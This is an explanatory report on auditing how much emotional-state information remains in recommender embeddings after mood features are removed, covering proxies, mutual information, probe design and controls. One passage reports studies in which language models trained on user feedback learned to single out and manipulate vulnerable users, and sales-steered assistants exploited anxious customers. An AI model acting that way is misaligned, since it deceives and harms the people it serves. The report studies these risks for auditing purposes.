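# Measuring the emotional information left in recommender user representations after mood inputs are removed

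## What is residual emotional-state information?

A recommender system picks a few songs, films or products from a large catalogue to show each person. Most large recommenders represent each person and item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and offer people the items whose embeddings are closest to their own. Some services have also given their recommenders information about how people feel. If a service later withdraws that information, its embeddings may still vary with people's moods, because moods affect what people play, skip and click. Residual emotional-state information, or residual mood information for short, is this remaining dependence on mood.

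### From a listening history to an embedding

*Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Spotify builds a user embedding, the vector that summarises one person's history. Each track has two vectors of 80 numbers, one derived from its audio and one that places tracks close together when they often appear in the same playlists. For each listener, the system aggregates these vectors over the past week, month and six months, then adds the country of registration, the devices used and counts of activity. The encoder network of an autoencoder compresses all this into 120 numbers, which are the user embedding. A decoder network reconstructs the input from them, and training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction error is small. Spotify recomputes the embedding daily, and several times a day for active listeners, but one bad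 evening still affects it less than six months of listening.

The encoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the input, so if a month of low mood changes a listener's audio summaries, some trace of that month can end up in the 120 numbers, even though no step in this procedure is meant to capture mood.

A session embedding covers only what a user has done in the current session, and it can change within minutes. Hu, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *From Sessions to Serving*, built one for the website of the software company Autodesk. Their system splits a visitor's activity into a session list, which holds clicks made since the current session began, and a history list, which covers the preceding days. It replaces each item with a vector computed from the item's title and description, and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, condenses each list into one vector. A final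 network merges the two vectors with the time of the request, the visitor's location and device, and other features. Hu and colleagues also call this merged vector a user embedding, so an auditor has to check what went into a "user embedding" before assuming it changes slowly.

### Mood features, and why a service drops them

Mood features are inputs that a service collects because they describe how someone feels. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes one example from the French music service Deezer, where the listener picks one of six moods, such as "Chill", "Melancholy" or "Party", from an on-screen wheel. Another example is a sentiment score, a number for how positive the text of a review or post is. Mood features can also come from wearables. *EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads electrical brain activity from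 a consumer headband, turns it into two mood coordinates and uses them to re-rank songs. The paper describes the coordinates as proxies, not validated emotion recognition.

Engineers remove a mood feature by deleting its column from the input data and retraining the recommender on the rest. Deleting the column is as simple as adding one. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021), which combines music session embeddings with the weekday, hour and device, notes that mood could be added to those inputs "effortlessly".

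Mood inputs are usually removed out of concern that a system trained for conversion (purchases, sign-ups, longer listening) may learn to treat people differently when they are in a low mood, if their mood changes how they respond. The clearest evidence comes from chat assistants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users rewarded harmful advice, the models learned, without being told to, to pick them out from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told assistants to steer customers towards a particular option. Across nine open models, this goal increased how often assistants used a customer's stated situation as a sales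 argument, and the increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for customers who said they were anxious than for matched customers who said they were calm. Neither experiment involved a recommender, but Williams and colleagues point out that recommenders commonly train on user feedback under similar incentives.

### Why the information can outlast the column

A proxy is a remaining input that correlates with a removed one. For example, the day of the week can be a proxy for the mood a listener selects. Bontempelli and colleagues plotted two weeks of Deezer streams by selected mood and found that "Party" rose on Fridays and weekends, while "Focus" was more common on weekdays. A recommender that still receives the day of the week therefore has some information about which mood the listener would have selected. This information about feelings is limited because Deezer's six categories mix emotions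 with activities, and part of the pattern only reflects when people work and go out.

The songs themselves are another proxy. Deezer's curators labelled thousands of songs by hand, and the company then trained classifiers to score millions more for each mood from the audio alone. Even without the wheel or the mood scores, a session full of songs that would score high on "Melancholy" remains in the input. People also play sad songs when they are content, so how closely these choices follow mood has to be measured.

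Some proxies for mood do not resemble mood data. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) describes a music recommender that represents a listener's emotional state by running averages of keystrokes, key-hold time, mouse clicks and mouse-button hold time. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Grassley (2025) relayed a whistleblower's allegation that the company could identify when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, treated this as a sign of low mood and told advertisers. Meta has pointed to its 2017 statement that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state", which Grassley called apparently misleading in light of internal messages. Whether or not the allegation is true, removing every column with "mood" in its name would leave a log of deleted photos in place.

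Past use of a mood feature also leaves emotional information in user representations. Suppose a service with a Deezer-style mood wheel and Spotify-style six-month listening summaries switches the wheel off in March. The songs that listeners heard in February because they had pressed "Melancholy" stay in their summaries until August.

A model that no longer receives a user's gender can still partly infer it from their occupation, as Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. They trained a standard recommender on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, without any demographic input, and then tried to predict gender from the user embeddings. They were right for 77.8% of users, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "male". When they predicted which of seven age groups each user belonged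 to, they were right for 44.9%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common group. Later work has found similar leaks of private attributes from other recommenders' user embeddings, as Beková and Alves (2026) note in their literature review in *Encoded but Exposed*. Mood is harder to predict than any of these attributes because a bad mood affects only the ratings a person gives over a few hours, while gender and age can affect all of them.

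### Emotion, mood and trait

Hasan and Bunescu follow the psychologist Klaus Scherer in separating affective states by how long they last and what triggers them. An emotion is a short, intense response to something specific, such as anger at an insult. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and need not have an object; a person can be irritable all afternoon about nothing in particular. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as a tendency to be gloomy. Clinical depression, by contrast, is a disorder that clinicians diagnose from a set of symptoms over at least two weeks, so an evening of feeling "depressed" in the everyday sense does not qualify.

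These time scales matter because embeddings also change at different speeds. A slow-changing user embedding is better suited to reflecting a trait, or a depression that lasts for months, than one afternoon's irritability. A session embedding can in principle reflect that irritability. It can also reflect a trait if habitually gloomy people have recognisable sessions on good days as well as bad ones.

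Researchers often describe how someone feels with two numbers. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm or drowsy to activated. Joy is high on both and sadness is low on both. Anxiety combines unpleasant valence with high arousal, so anxious people and sad people may share a "low mood" label while behaving differently in an app. Anyone measuring "low mood" has to specify which of the two states they mean.

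### An invented example

The following invented example recurs throughout this report. A music service has removed its mood selector and wants to know what emotional information its session embeddings still contain. It recruits 110 volunteers, who each send 15 mood reports over a few weeks by answering phone prompts about how pleasant or unpleasant they feel at that moment (their valence). Psychologists call this method experience sampling. The service labels a report "low" if its valence falls below a fixed cut-off. Of the 1,650 reports, 495 (30%) are low. The service stores the session embedding from the moment of each report, then trains a probe, a separate model that predicts the label from the embedding while the recommender stays frozen. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.58.

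Data of this sort are scarce. *The BEATS Dataset* (2026) followed 30 people for 21 days with wristbands, a Spotify account and self-reports. It holds more than 10,000 hours of bodily signals, but only 262 overlap with music listening, or under nine hours per person. The participants also listened to playlists the researchers had selected, so their song choices reveal less than free listening would.

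### Dependence, in bits

Let X be everything the recommender still receives after the removal, Z the embedding it computes, and M the person's actual mood, here either low or not low. M' is the mood the volunteers reported, which can differ from M. Residual mood information exists when Z and M are statistically dependent, meaning that the chance of a low mood is not the same for all values of Z. No single number in the embedding has to represent mood, and dependence alone does not show whether the recommender uses the mood information.

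Information theory gives this dependence a size. The entropy of M measures the uncertainty about someone's mood before looking at anything:

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The sum runs over the possible moods, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If 30% of moods are low, as in the invented example, H(M) is 0.88 bits. Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty for someone who learns Z:

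I(Z;M) = H(M) − H(M|Z)

H(M|Z) is the average entropy of M that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when Z and M are independent, and it cannot exceed H(M).

Suppose a fifth of the volunteers' reports come after midnight, and that 42% of these are low, against 27% of the rest. The remaining entropy is 0.981 bits for the late reports and 0.841 for the others, or 0.869 on average. Knowing this single proxy, whether it is past midnight, therefore removes about 0.012 of the original 0.88 bits, little more than 1% of the uncertainty, even though a gap of 15 percentage points looks large in a chart.

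The data-processing inequality links the embedding to its input:

I(Z;M) ≤ I(X;M)

In words, computing something from X cannot create information about mood that X did not contain. The proof takes one line. The joint information that X and Z carry about M splits in two ways:

I(X;M) + I(Z;M|X) = I(Z;M) + I(X;M|Z)

I(Z;M|X) is the information Z adds about M beyond what X already provides. It is zero because the recommender computes Z from X alone. Since I(X;M|Z) cannot be negative, the inequality follows. This argument holds only if X includes everything used to compute Z, including any old user vector that engineers carried over from before the mood inputs were removed.

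The inequality gives only an upper bound on the emotional information in the embedding. Deleting the mood selector can lower that bound or leave it unchanged, but the retrained embedding may contain any amount of emotional information up to it. Retraining could even make the encoder extract more from the proxies, since the selector no longer supplies the same information directly.

Resheff and colleagues tried to establish a lower bound on the information in the user vector. Because the recommender computes its predictions from that vector, the same inequality implies that the vector carries at least as much information about a personal attribute as the predictions do. They then proved that the predictions must carry some information about the attribute if they remove more uncertainty about the user's choices than would remain for someone who knew the attribute. They concluded that any meaningful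 recommender leaks any user characteristic, which goes well beyond the theorem. Suppose the choice between playing and skipping a song has one bit of uncertainty, and mood accounts for 0.02 bits of it. The theorem then guarantees a leak only if the recommender's predictions account for more than 0.98 bits, which would make them almost perfect. When an attribute has only a weak influence on behaviour, the theorem therefore leaves open whether the vector leaks it, and researchers have to measure the leak directly.

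### Reading an AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common score for a probe. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen low report higher than a randomly chosen other report, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The midnight proxy alone would get 0.56, because 28% of the low reports come after midnight, compared with 17% of the others, and most pairs are ties.

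The invented probe's AUROC of 0.58 means it ranks about 58 of every 100 such pairs correctly, not that it labels 58% of reports correctly. A rule that labels every report "not low" is right 70% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

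## How much does everyday platform behaviour reveal about mood?

An embedding cannot contain more information about mood than the behaviour it summarises. Psychologists have measured how closely logged behaviour follows mood, in music apps and in phone use generally, and their results give a first idea of what a probe might find.

Several of these studies report R², the share of the variance in an outcome that a model accounts for. R² is 0% for a model that does no better than always predicting the average and 100% for a perfect one. It can be converted to an AUROC, for comparison with a probe, if we assume that people's moods and the model's predictions follow a joint normal distribution and count the lowest 30% of moods as low, as in the invented example. An R² of 1% then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, 2% to 0.57, 6% to 0.61 and 10% to 0.65. The invented probe's AUROC of 0.58 corresponds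 to an R² of about 3%. An R² that looks negligible can therefore correspond to an AUROC visibly above 0.5, the value for guessing.

### Logged music choices

*Revisiting the Digital Jukebox in Daily Life* uses listening logs to test mood management theory, which holds that people choose entertainment to end bad moods and prolong good ones. If so, someone who feels low should tend to pick cheerful music. The preregistered study combined two weeks of Spotify logs and audio features from 144 listeners with 6,864 experience-sampling surveys. The results largely did not support the theory.

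One possible explanation is that Spotify's recommender picked many of the songs. The researchers checked this and found that more algorithmic personalisation neither strengthened nor distorted the patterns the theory predicts.

Song choice and mood can be related even when a study finds a null result for mood management theory, because the theory predicts a particular direction. Suppose that half of all listeners play sadder songs when they feel low, with a correlation of 0.3 between their mood and the songs' valence (here, how cheerful the music sounds), and that the other half play more cheerful ones, with a correlation of −0.3. The average correlation is zero, but a model that can distinguish the two groups could account for 9% of the variance in each person's mood. If the embedding distinguishes them, a probe can learn to predict different moods from the same song choice.

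Jones, Di Cara and colleagues were more optimistic in *Mood Music* (2025). They collected 7,520 mood records from 171 University of Bristol students, four times a day for two weeks, and obtained the Spotify histories of 163 of them. They concluded that Spotify data are "a useful source of real-time information about mood". Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so their conclusion is hard to compare with the null results. The histories contain about four million tracks, or roughly 25,000 per student, which is more than anyone could play in two weeks, so most of the listening has no matching mood record.

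### Why other studies found a closer match

Greb, Steffens and Schlotz (2019) found in *Modeling Music-Selection Behavior in Everyday Life* that people chose music to match their moods. The researchers prompted 119 young, frequent listeners 14 times a day for ten days. Those listening to music when prompted reported how they had felt when they decided to listen, what they were doing and why they wanted music. They also rated the music on seven-step scales such as "sad–happy" and "calming–exciting".

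The analysis covered 2,674 situations in which participants had chosen the music. When people's valence was one point above their own average, they rated their music 0.14 points happier. One extra point of arousal was associated with music that was 0.11 points more exciting. Greb and colleagues saw the first result as confirming earlier work by Thoma and colleagues and by Randall and Rickard.

The most important difference from the logged studies is probably that participants described the music themselves. Someone in a good mood may hear the same song as happier, which would produce a correlation even if mood had no effect on the choice of song. Greb and colleagues list this reliance on self-ratings as a limitation and suggest comparing the ratings with features computed from the audio, which do not change with the listener's mood.

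The match between mood and music seems even stronger when people report their listening from memory. In an earlier survey by the same group, people recalled three listening situations, and each additional point of valence went with music that was 0.21 points happier. In the later study, where people reported situations as they happened, the figure was 0.14. Greb and colleagues attribute such gaps to memory biases and a tendency to give stereotyped answers. The largely null result from Spotify's logs would also fit a pattern in which the match weakens as researchers rely less on people's own descriptions of their listening.

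Mood can also affect music choice in two opposite ways at once. In Greb and colleagues' data, people in a better mood than usual were more likely to want music they could move to, which was associated with happier songs. They were also more likely to listen for intellectual stimulation, which was associated with sadder songs. The coefficient of 0.14 is what remained after the model accounted for these reasons. The two tendencies partly cancel in a streaming log because it contains the songs but not the reasons for listening.

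Some evidence suggests that listeners differ as they do in the Spotify example. When Greb and colleagues let the effects of mood, activity and other circumstances vary from person to person, 24 of the 40 effects varied significantly. The average effect of arousal on tempo was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between listeners. If these individual effects follow a bell curve, feeling more activated went with *slower* music for more than a third of listeners. The effect of valence on how happy the music was, however, hardly varied. Averaging across listeners could therefore hide a link between arousal and tempo, but it is less likely to hide one between valence and happy music.

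The same study shows why session embeddings could reflect mood. On average, 84% of the variance in the ratings of the music was between situations for the same person, and only 16% was between people. Mood can explain only part of that 84%, which also includes the effects of activity, company and the reason for listening, as well as error in the ratings.

### Phone use and mood

Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, followed 10,099 adults for up to four weeks in a collaboration between the University of Oregon and Google. An app on each participant's Android phone logged screen time by hour and by app category. At eight each morning, participants received a prompt on their phones to report how they had been feeling over the last day, with five possible answers from "very bad" to "very good".

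Time in social media apps had no significant overall link with mood in the same week or the next. People who spent more time than others in other kinds of apps reported slightly worse moods (absolute coefficient 0.060), but people reported slightly better moods when they used those apps more than they usually did (0.025). A probe trained on differences between people could therefore learn that heavy use indicates low mood, and then be wrong about when a particular person feels low.

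The models that predicted mood from phone use had an R² of 3.3% to 4.6%, including the contribution of age and gender. Younger people and women reported lower moods, and Winbush and colleagues conclude that such factors matter far more than app use. They calculated that the effect of app use was so small that a typical participant would need 70 extra minutes of use in every hour to move one point down the five-point mood scale.

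The contribution of age and gender still matters for a recommender, because Resheff and colleagues could partly predict both from user embeddings. An embedding may therefore contain some information about which users tend to feel low but none about when they do. By the conversion above, an R² of 4.6% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60, and a probe could get part of the way to that score by recognising young women.

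These results are based on weekly averages for two broad groups of apps. Winbush and colleagues also ran the analysis from one day to the next and found similar results. To protect privacy, however, their app did not record which individual apps people opened or what they played, read or skipped.

### Web use and depressive symptoms

Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) used more detailed logs and an outcome that changes more slowly in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*. They recorded the apps and websites that 1,146 German adults used over six months, with the time and length of each visit. Once a month, participants answered the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often nine symptoms of depression had bothered them in the previous two weeks. The researchers compared each set of answers with 13 measures of behaviour from the same two weeks.

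They also compared people whose symptoms were moderate to severe on average with people whose symptoms were minimal. On phones, the first group did 15% of its activity between midnight and six, compared with 11% for the second. The first group also had longer sessions (0.91 hours against 0.70) and spent more time on entertainment, messaging and social media. Suppose we take one person at random from each group and guess that the one with the larger share of night-time activity has the worse symptoms. If these measures follow bell curves, we would be right about 59% of the time, or about 60% if we used session length instead. The comparison leaves out everyone with symptoms in between, so the groups are easier to separate than they would be in a real population of users.

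On desktop computers, the links with symptoms were mostly reversed. People with more physical symptoms, such as fatigue, spent less time on news and shopping. A service that combines phone and desktop activity into one total could lose both signals.

Across all participants, the models had an R² of 3% to 10%, again with demographic variables included. When Wang and colleagues also included each participant's own stable level of symptoms, R² rose to between 42% and 76%. Most of the predictable variation was therefore in who had symptoms rather than when they got worse. A probe that had already seen a person's earlier answers could predict much of this variation just by recognising that person.

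Some of these links may be due to chance. With 13 measures, three kinds of symptom and two devices, the main models estimated 78 coefficients. Seven passed the usual 5% threshold, and about four would be expected to pass even if behaviour and symptoms were unrelated. The night-time result is among the more solid ones, since it also appeared in the group comparison after a correction for multiple tests. However, the PHQ-9 includes a question about trouble sleeping, so part of the link may only be that people who are awake at night use their phones and then report that they slept badly.

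### One model per person

Behaviour may predict mood better when each person has a separate model, because the same behaviour can be a sign of a bad day for one person and an ordinary habit for another. Langener, Bringmann and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, tried this with 11 students, who sent 1,313 mood reports over 28 days. The predictors went well beyond what a platform could log, and included calls, location and app use from the phone as well as the students' own accounts of their conversations and how close they felt to the people involved.

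For each student, the researchers trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained each forest on a short stretch of recent reports, tested it on the next three, and moved the window forward. For most students, the best model did better than simply predicting the average of their recent reports. But the average R² was only 0.06, both for positive feelings such as happiness and for negative ones such as stress.

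Even this figure is probably too favourable, because Langener and colleagues tried 36 combinations of predictors, hours of behaviour covered and number of past reports used for training for each student and outcome, then reported the one with the highest R² on the test data. For one student's negative feelings, R² ranged from −0.74, much worse than predicting the average, to 0.21 across models using the same kind of predictor. Phone data alone gave the best result for only three of the 11 students, and a recommender would normally have access to even less data than the phone collected.

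In one respect, though, the study made prediction harder than an audit would. Langener and colleagues wanted to predict mood in advance, so they discarded all behaviour from the hour before each report. An audit would include that hour, because a session embedding stored at the time of the report mostly describes it.

### Why these figures are not ceilings

Let F be the features that a study uses, such as the valence and energy (how intense the music sounds) of the songs in a music log. Researchers calculate F from the log X, just as a recommender calculates its embedding Z from X. By the data-processing inequality, neither F nor Z can contain more information about mood than X does, but either could contain more than the other. A weak link between mood and two audio features therefore does not limit what the embedding can reveal, because the embedding is calculated from the whole log.

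Two sessions can have identical audio features even when the listeners behave very differently. Suppose one listener plays ten songs from start to finish on a Saturday afternoon. Another starts the same ten songs at 3 a.m., abandons nine within seconds and plays the tenth to the end. Both sessions have the same valence and energy when averaged over every song started, but a session embedding that uses skips, times and song order can separate them.

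Skips may contain information about mood that the sound of the songs does not, because both skipping and mood vary with context. *Why Context Matters* (2025) describes a dataset that combines people's listening with what they were doing, who they were with and why they were listening. Sessions from different contexts differed significantly in how often people skipped songs, how closely they listened and how many genres they played, and also in how their happiness, sadness, stress and energy changed. These differences do not establish that people skip more when they feel worse in the same context.

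Most of the studies used statistical models that fit straight-line relationships, which miss combinations such as "many skips, but only late at night". Random forests can find such combinations, but Langener and colleagues trained each of theirs on only 15 to 30 reports. Error in the mood reports also lowers the R² in all these studies.

A recommender learns its embedding from the behaviour of many people, including those who never report a mood. It may therefore have already compressed skips, times and sequences into a few useful patterns before anyone trains a probe. It may equally have discarded the information that varied with mood, because it did not help predict the next song.

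The figures could also overstate how much a music service's data reveals about mood. Those from phones and web browsers are based on behaviour that the service does not record, such as late-night messaging or time spent at home, and some include demographic variables that it may not hold. A music embedding could contain less information about mood than a phone log but still more than the valence and energy of its songs.

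## How is mood read out of a user or session embedding?

Studies of songs, skips and screen time show only what an embedding might contain. To check a particular embedding, an auditor trains a probe on it, as the invented music service did with its session embeddings. Training the probe is simple, but storing the right embeddings beforehand and interpreting a score such as 0.58 take more care.

### Training a probe

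The auditor first freezes the recommender, so that only the probe's parameters change during training. If training on the mood labels also changed the recommender, its embeddings would pick up mood information that they did not contain before. The auditor must also remove any randomness from the embeddings. MultVAE, a recommender that appears in much of this research, condenses a user's history into a probability distribution and then draws the user's vector from it at random. When probing MultVAE, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, skipped this draw and used the encoder's direct output.

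Next, the auditor pairs each mood report with the embedding as it stood just before the phone prompt. Suppose a volunteer reports a low mood at 6 p.m. and the service recomputes her user embedding overnight. The new embedding also reflects what she played after the report, perhaps to cheer herself up, so a probe could score well on it by detecting how people respond to a low mood. A service that overwrites old embeddings therefore has to save time-stamped copies, starting on the first day of the study.

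The auditor then chooses a family of probes. The simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

p(low | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is one embedding, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Like random forests, they can learn combinations of behaviours. Logistic regression misses these combinations unless the embedding already represents them in a simple form.

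A small neural network can also learn combinations, but it has many more parameters. For an embedding of 120 numbers, like Spotify's, logistic regression has 121 parameters, while a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 12,201, more than seven for every mood report in the invented study. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of this size recovered personal attributes from user embeddings better than tree-based probes did, but most of its datasets had thousands of labelled users.

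Each family of probes has settings to tune, such as the depth of the trees or the penalty on large weights. The auditor chooses the family and its settings on one group of people and scores the chosen probe once on another. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) divided users into five groups, trained on three, tuned on the fourth, tested on the fifth and then rotated the groups. With 110 volunteers, each round would have 66 people for training, 22 for tuning and 22 for testing. After five rounds, every report has one prediction from a probe that was not trained or tuned on data from the person who sent it.

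All 15 reports from one volunteer must stay in the same group because they resemble one another. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the same precaution in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, when they probed the internal states of language models during step-by-step reasoning. They tested each probe only on questions left out of its training data, because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

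### Who feels low, and when

If the service recomputes a user embedding once a day, a probe gives that day's morning and evening mood reports the same score, even if the person felt fine in the morning and miserable in the evening. The embedding changes slowly over a few weeks, so any mood information a probe finds in it will mostly be about which people tend to feel low.

Differences between people are enough to produce the invented service's score. Suppose half the volunteers say they feel low in 37% of their reports and the other half in 23%. A probe that identifies only which half someone belongs to has an AUROC of 0.58, although it has no information about when anyone feels low.

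A user embedding could reflect stable differences between listeners, such as musical taste. Korzeniowski, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Mood Classification Using Listening Data*, combined the listening records of about a million people with mood tags, such as "energetic" or "gloomy", that music editors gave to albums. On average, 65.4% of a listener's plays carried that listener's most common tag. Some of this consistency is due to chance, because the matched data hold only about nine entries per listener and each song has about nine tags. With so few entries and so many tags, some tag is bound to recur.

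A session embedding's score may reflect both which users feel low and when they feel low. A service might discard session embeddings when people leave the app but keep user embeddings for years. An auditor who tests only one type could therefore clear a system even though the other type still reveals mood.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A simple way to see what a probe scores by luck is to shuffle the mood labels at random, retrain the probe and score it again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, a study of geographical knowledge in language models, repeated this ten times and took the mean. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) also expressed its results as the share of the control's error that the real probe eliminated:

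1 − (error on the real labels / error on the shuffled labels)

With shuffled labels, the AUROC for the invented service should be about 0.5. If the average over many shuffles is clearly higher, the procedure has a flaw, such as choosing settings by their test scores. With 495 low reports out of 1,650, the AUROC from a single shuffle would typically be within about 0.016 of 0.5, so a result of 0.58 looks very unlikely to be due to chance.

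That comparison is too generous because it treats the 1,650 reports as independent, when they come from only 110 people. If a few gloomy volunteers happen to like jazz, the probe may learn a chance link between jazz and low mood. The auditor can allow for this by swapping whole sets of 15 labels between volunteers, so that each set stays intact but is assigned to the wrong person. Scores then vary more between shuffles, and 0.58 has to stand out from that wider range.

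Shuffling the mood labels within each volunteer's reports shows how much of the probe's score depends on when people feel low. Each person keeps the same number of low reports, but the reports are no longer matched to their sessions. If the hypothetical score fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, most of what the probe found would be about who tends to feel low rather than when.

A control task tests whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the method for probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

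A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. The network's high score on real parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

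Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the network's control score to 80.6%, while its real score hardly changed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a high score reflects the probe's own capacity.

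In a mood study, the closest counterpart to a word in Hewitt and Liang's control task is a person, so the auditor gives each volunteer one random label for all 15 reports and trains the probe to predict it. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that also occur in the training data. The control score should therefore be about 0.5 if no volunteer is in both the training and test sets. A higher average over many random labellings would mean that some volunteers' reports were in both sets.

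Songs can serve as a second control because different volunteers play the same hits. The auditor gives each song a random label and assigns that label to every session that ended with the song. If the probe predicts these labels well for new people, it can memorise songs, and its mood score might come from a few hits that happened to precede reports of low mood.

### Tracing the information to its source

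After ruling out luck and memorisation, the auditor can investigate how the mood information got into the embedding. One way is to compare the recommender with an untrained copy that has the same structure but random parameters. If the recommender computes its embeddings from people's histories, even a random network passes on some of the information in those histories. If the untrained copy scores 0.57 and the trained one scores 0.58, training has done little to make mood easier to read, but the service is still storing the information.

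The untrained comparison is much less useful for recommenders that keep a table with one vector per user. Chen and colleagues start these vectors as random numbers unrelated to anyone's behaviour, so an untrained table will score about 0.5 whatever the histories contain.

Another comparison trains a probe on the raw logs. By the data-processing inequality, the logs contain at least as much information about mood as the embedding does, but a probe may still score lower on them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does but is of little use to anyone without the key. Similarly, mood information is hard to extract from a log of 25,000 songs and timestamps. If probes score 0.62 on the logs and 0.58 on the embedding, the recommender has probably discarded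 some mood information or made it harder to extract. If the score on the logs is 0.55, the more likely explanation is that the probe could not extract the information they contain.

Comparison with a third version of the recommender, trained with the mood feature switched on, shows how much mood information the removal took out. A service may end up with models of both kinds when it adds a mood feature. Bontempelli and colleagues explain that Deezer's Flow playlists ignored mood until the company added the mood wheel in October 2021. A fair comparison requires training both versions on the same logs, because people who use a mood wheel also hear different songs.

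If the version with the mood feature scores 0.66 and the version without it scores 0.58, removing the feature has reduced the mood information in the embedding, and the probe can detect the difference. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the feature may have carried little information about how people felt, or the proxies may already have supplied the same information. Proxies would be the obvious explanation for a system like MoMusic, which, according to Hasan and Bunescu, infers mood from a song's tempo. If its mood score were deleted, the recommender could still recover the same information from the tempo.

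### What the embedding adds to the clock

In the invented study, knowing only whether it is past midnight gives an AUROC of 0.56, and the embedding gives 0.58. The 0.02 difference equals what the embedding adds to the clock only if the embedding's information includes everything the clock provides.

Suppose instead that the embedding contains nothing about the time of day and that its score comes entirely from skips. If the clock and skip signals are independent and follow bell curves, a probe that receives both the clock and the embedding has an AUROC of about 0.60, so the embedding adds 0.04 to the clock's 0.56. Subtracting the clock's score from the embedding's can even give a negative answer. An embedding that scores 0.54 on its own would get −0.02, but under the same assumptions it would raise the combined score from 0.56 to 0.57.

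Conditional probing avoids this mistake. Let B be the baseline, here the time of day. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on B together with Z and another on B together with a row of zeros, and subtract the second score from the first:

score[B, Z] − score[B, 0]

The zeros replace the missing embedding and carry no information. Because the first probe receives B directly, the embedding is neither penalized for lacking information the clock already supplies nor credited for repeating it.

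If the score measures how much probability the probe gives to the correct label, this difference estimates a quantity in bits, the conditional usable information:

I_V(Z→M | B) = H_V(M | B) − H_V(M | B, Z)

V is the chosen family of probes. H_V(M | B) is the uncertainty about mood that remains when the best probe in V receives only B, and H_V(M | B, Z) is the uncertainty that remains when the best probe in V receives both B and Z.

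Subtraction and conditional probing gave different results for ELMo. Hewitt and colleagues used the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context, as the baseline. By subtraction, the highest layer added 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech and the layer below it added 0.20. By conditional probing, the figures were 0.20 for the highest layer and 0.22 for the one below. Half of the gap found by subtraction arose because the highest layer had lost some of the information about the words themselves.

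With few mood reports, conditional probing can give a negative result. The probe with the embedding has 120 more parameters to fit than the probe with zeros, so it may learn patterns that do not hold for new people. A negative result in the invented study could therefore mean that 66 people were too few to train on.

The right baseline depends on what the auditor wants to know. Age and gender are natural choices, because both predict mood and a probe may recover both from an embedding. Using the user embedding as the baseline and adding the session embedding shows what the current session reveals beyond someone's long-term profile. An embedding that scores zero after conditioning on the hour can still be harmful, because a service that can read the hour from it can use the hour to guess who is feeling low.

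### Gender, age and country

The best evidence that such probes work on recommenders comes from personal attributes that the models never received as inputs. In the most recent comparison, *LEGO* (2025), Yu, Fang and colleagues trained three recommenders on the film ratings that Resheff and colleagues had used in 2018, then predicted each user's gender from the user embedding. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of women and the share of men identified correctly, so always answering "male" scores only 50%. The probes scored between 71% and 76% across the three models.

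Earlier studies found similar results. On the film data, three research teams measured 72.1%, 70.7% and 69.8% for MultVAE, which is close agreement given their different code and settings. The table also shows the scores after each team tried to remove the attribute. "Films" refers to the collection of a million ratings, and "music" refers to one of two samples of listening histories from Last.fm.

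| Source | Recommender | Data | Attribute | Before (%) | After (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | NCF | films | gender | 76.1 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Yu and colleagues | LightGCN | films | gender | 71.3 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Yu and colleagues | MultVAE | films | gender | 72.1 | 53.2 | 50 |
| Chen and colleagues | NMF | films | gender | 76.0 | 50.4 | 50 |
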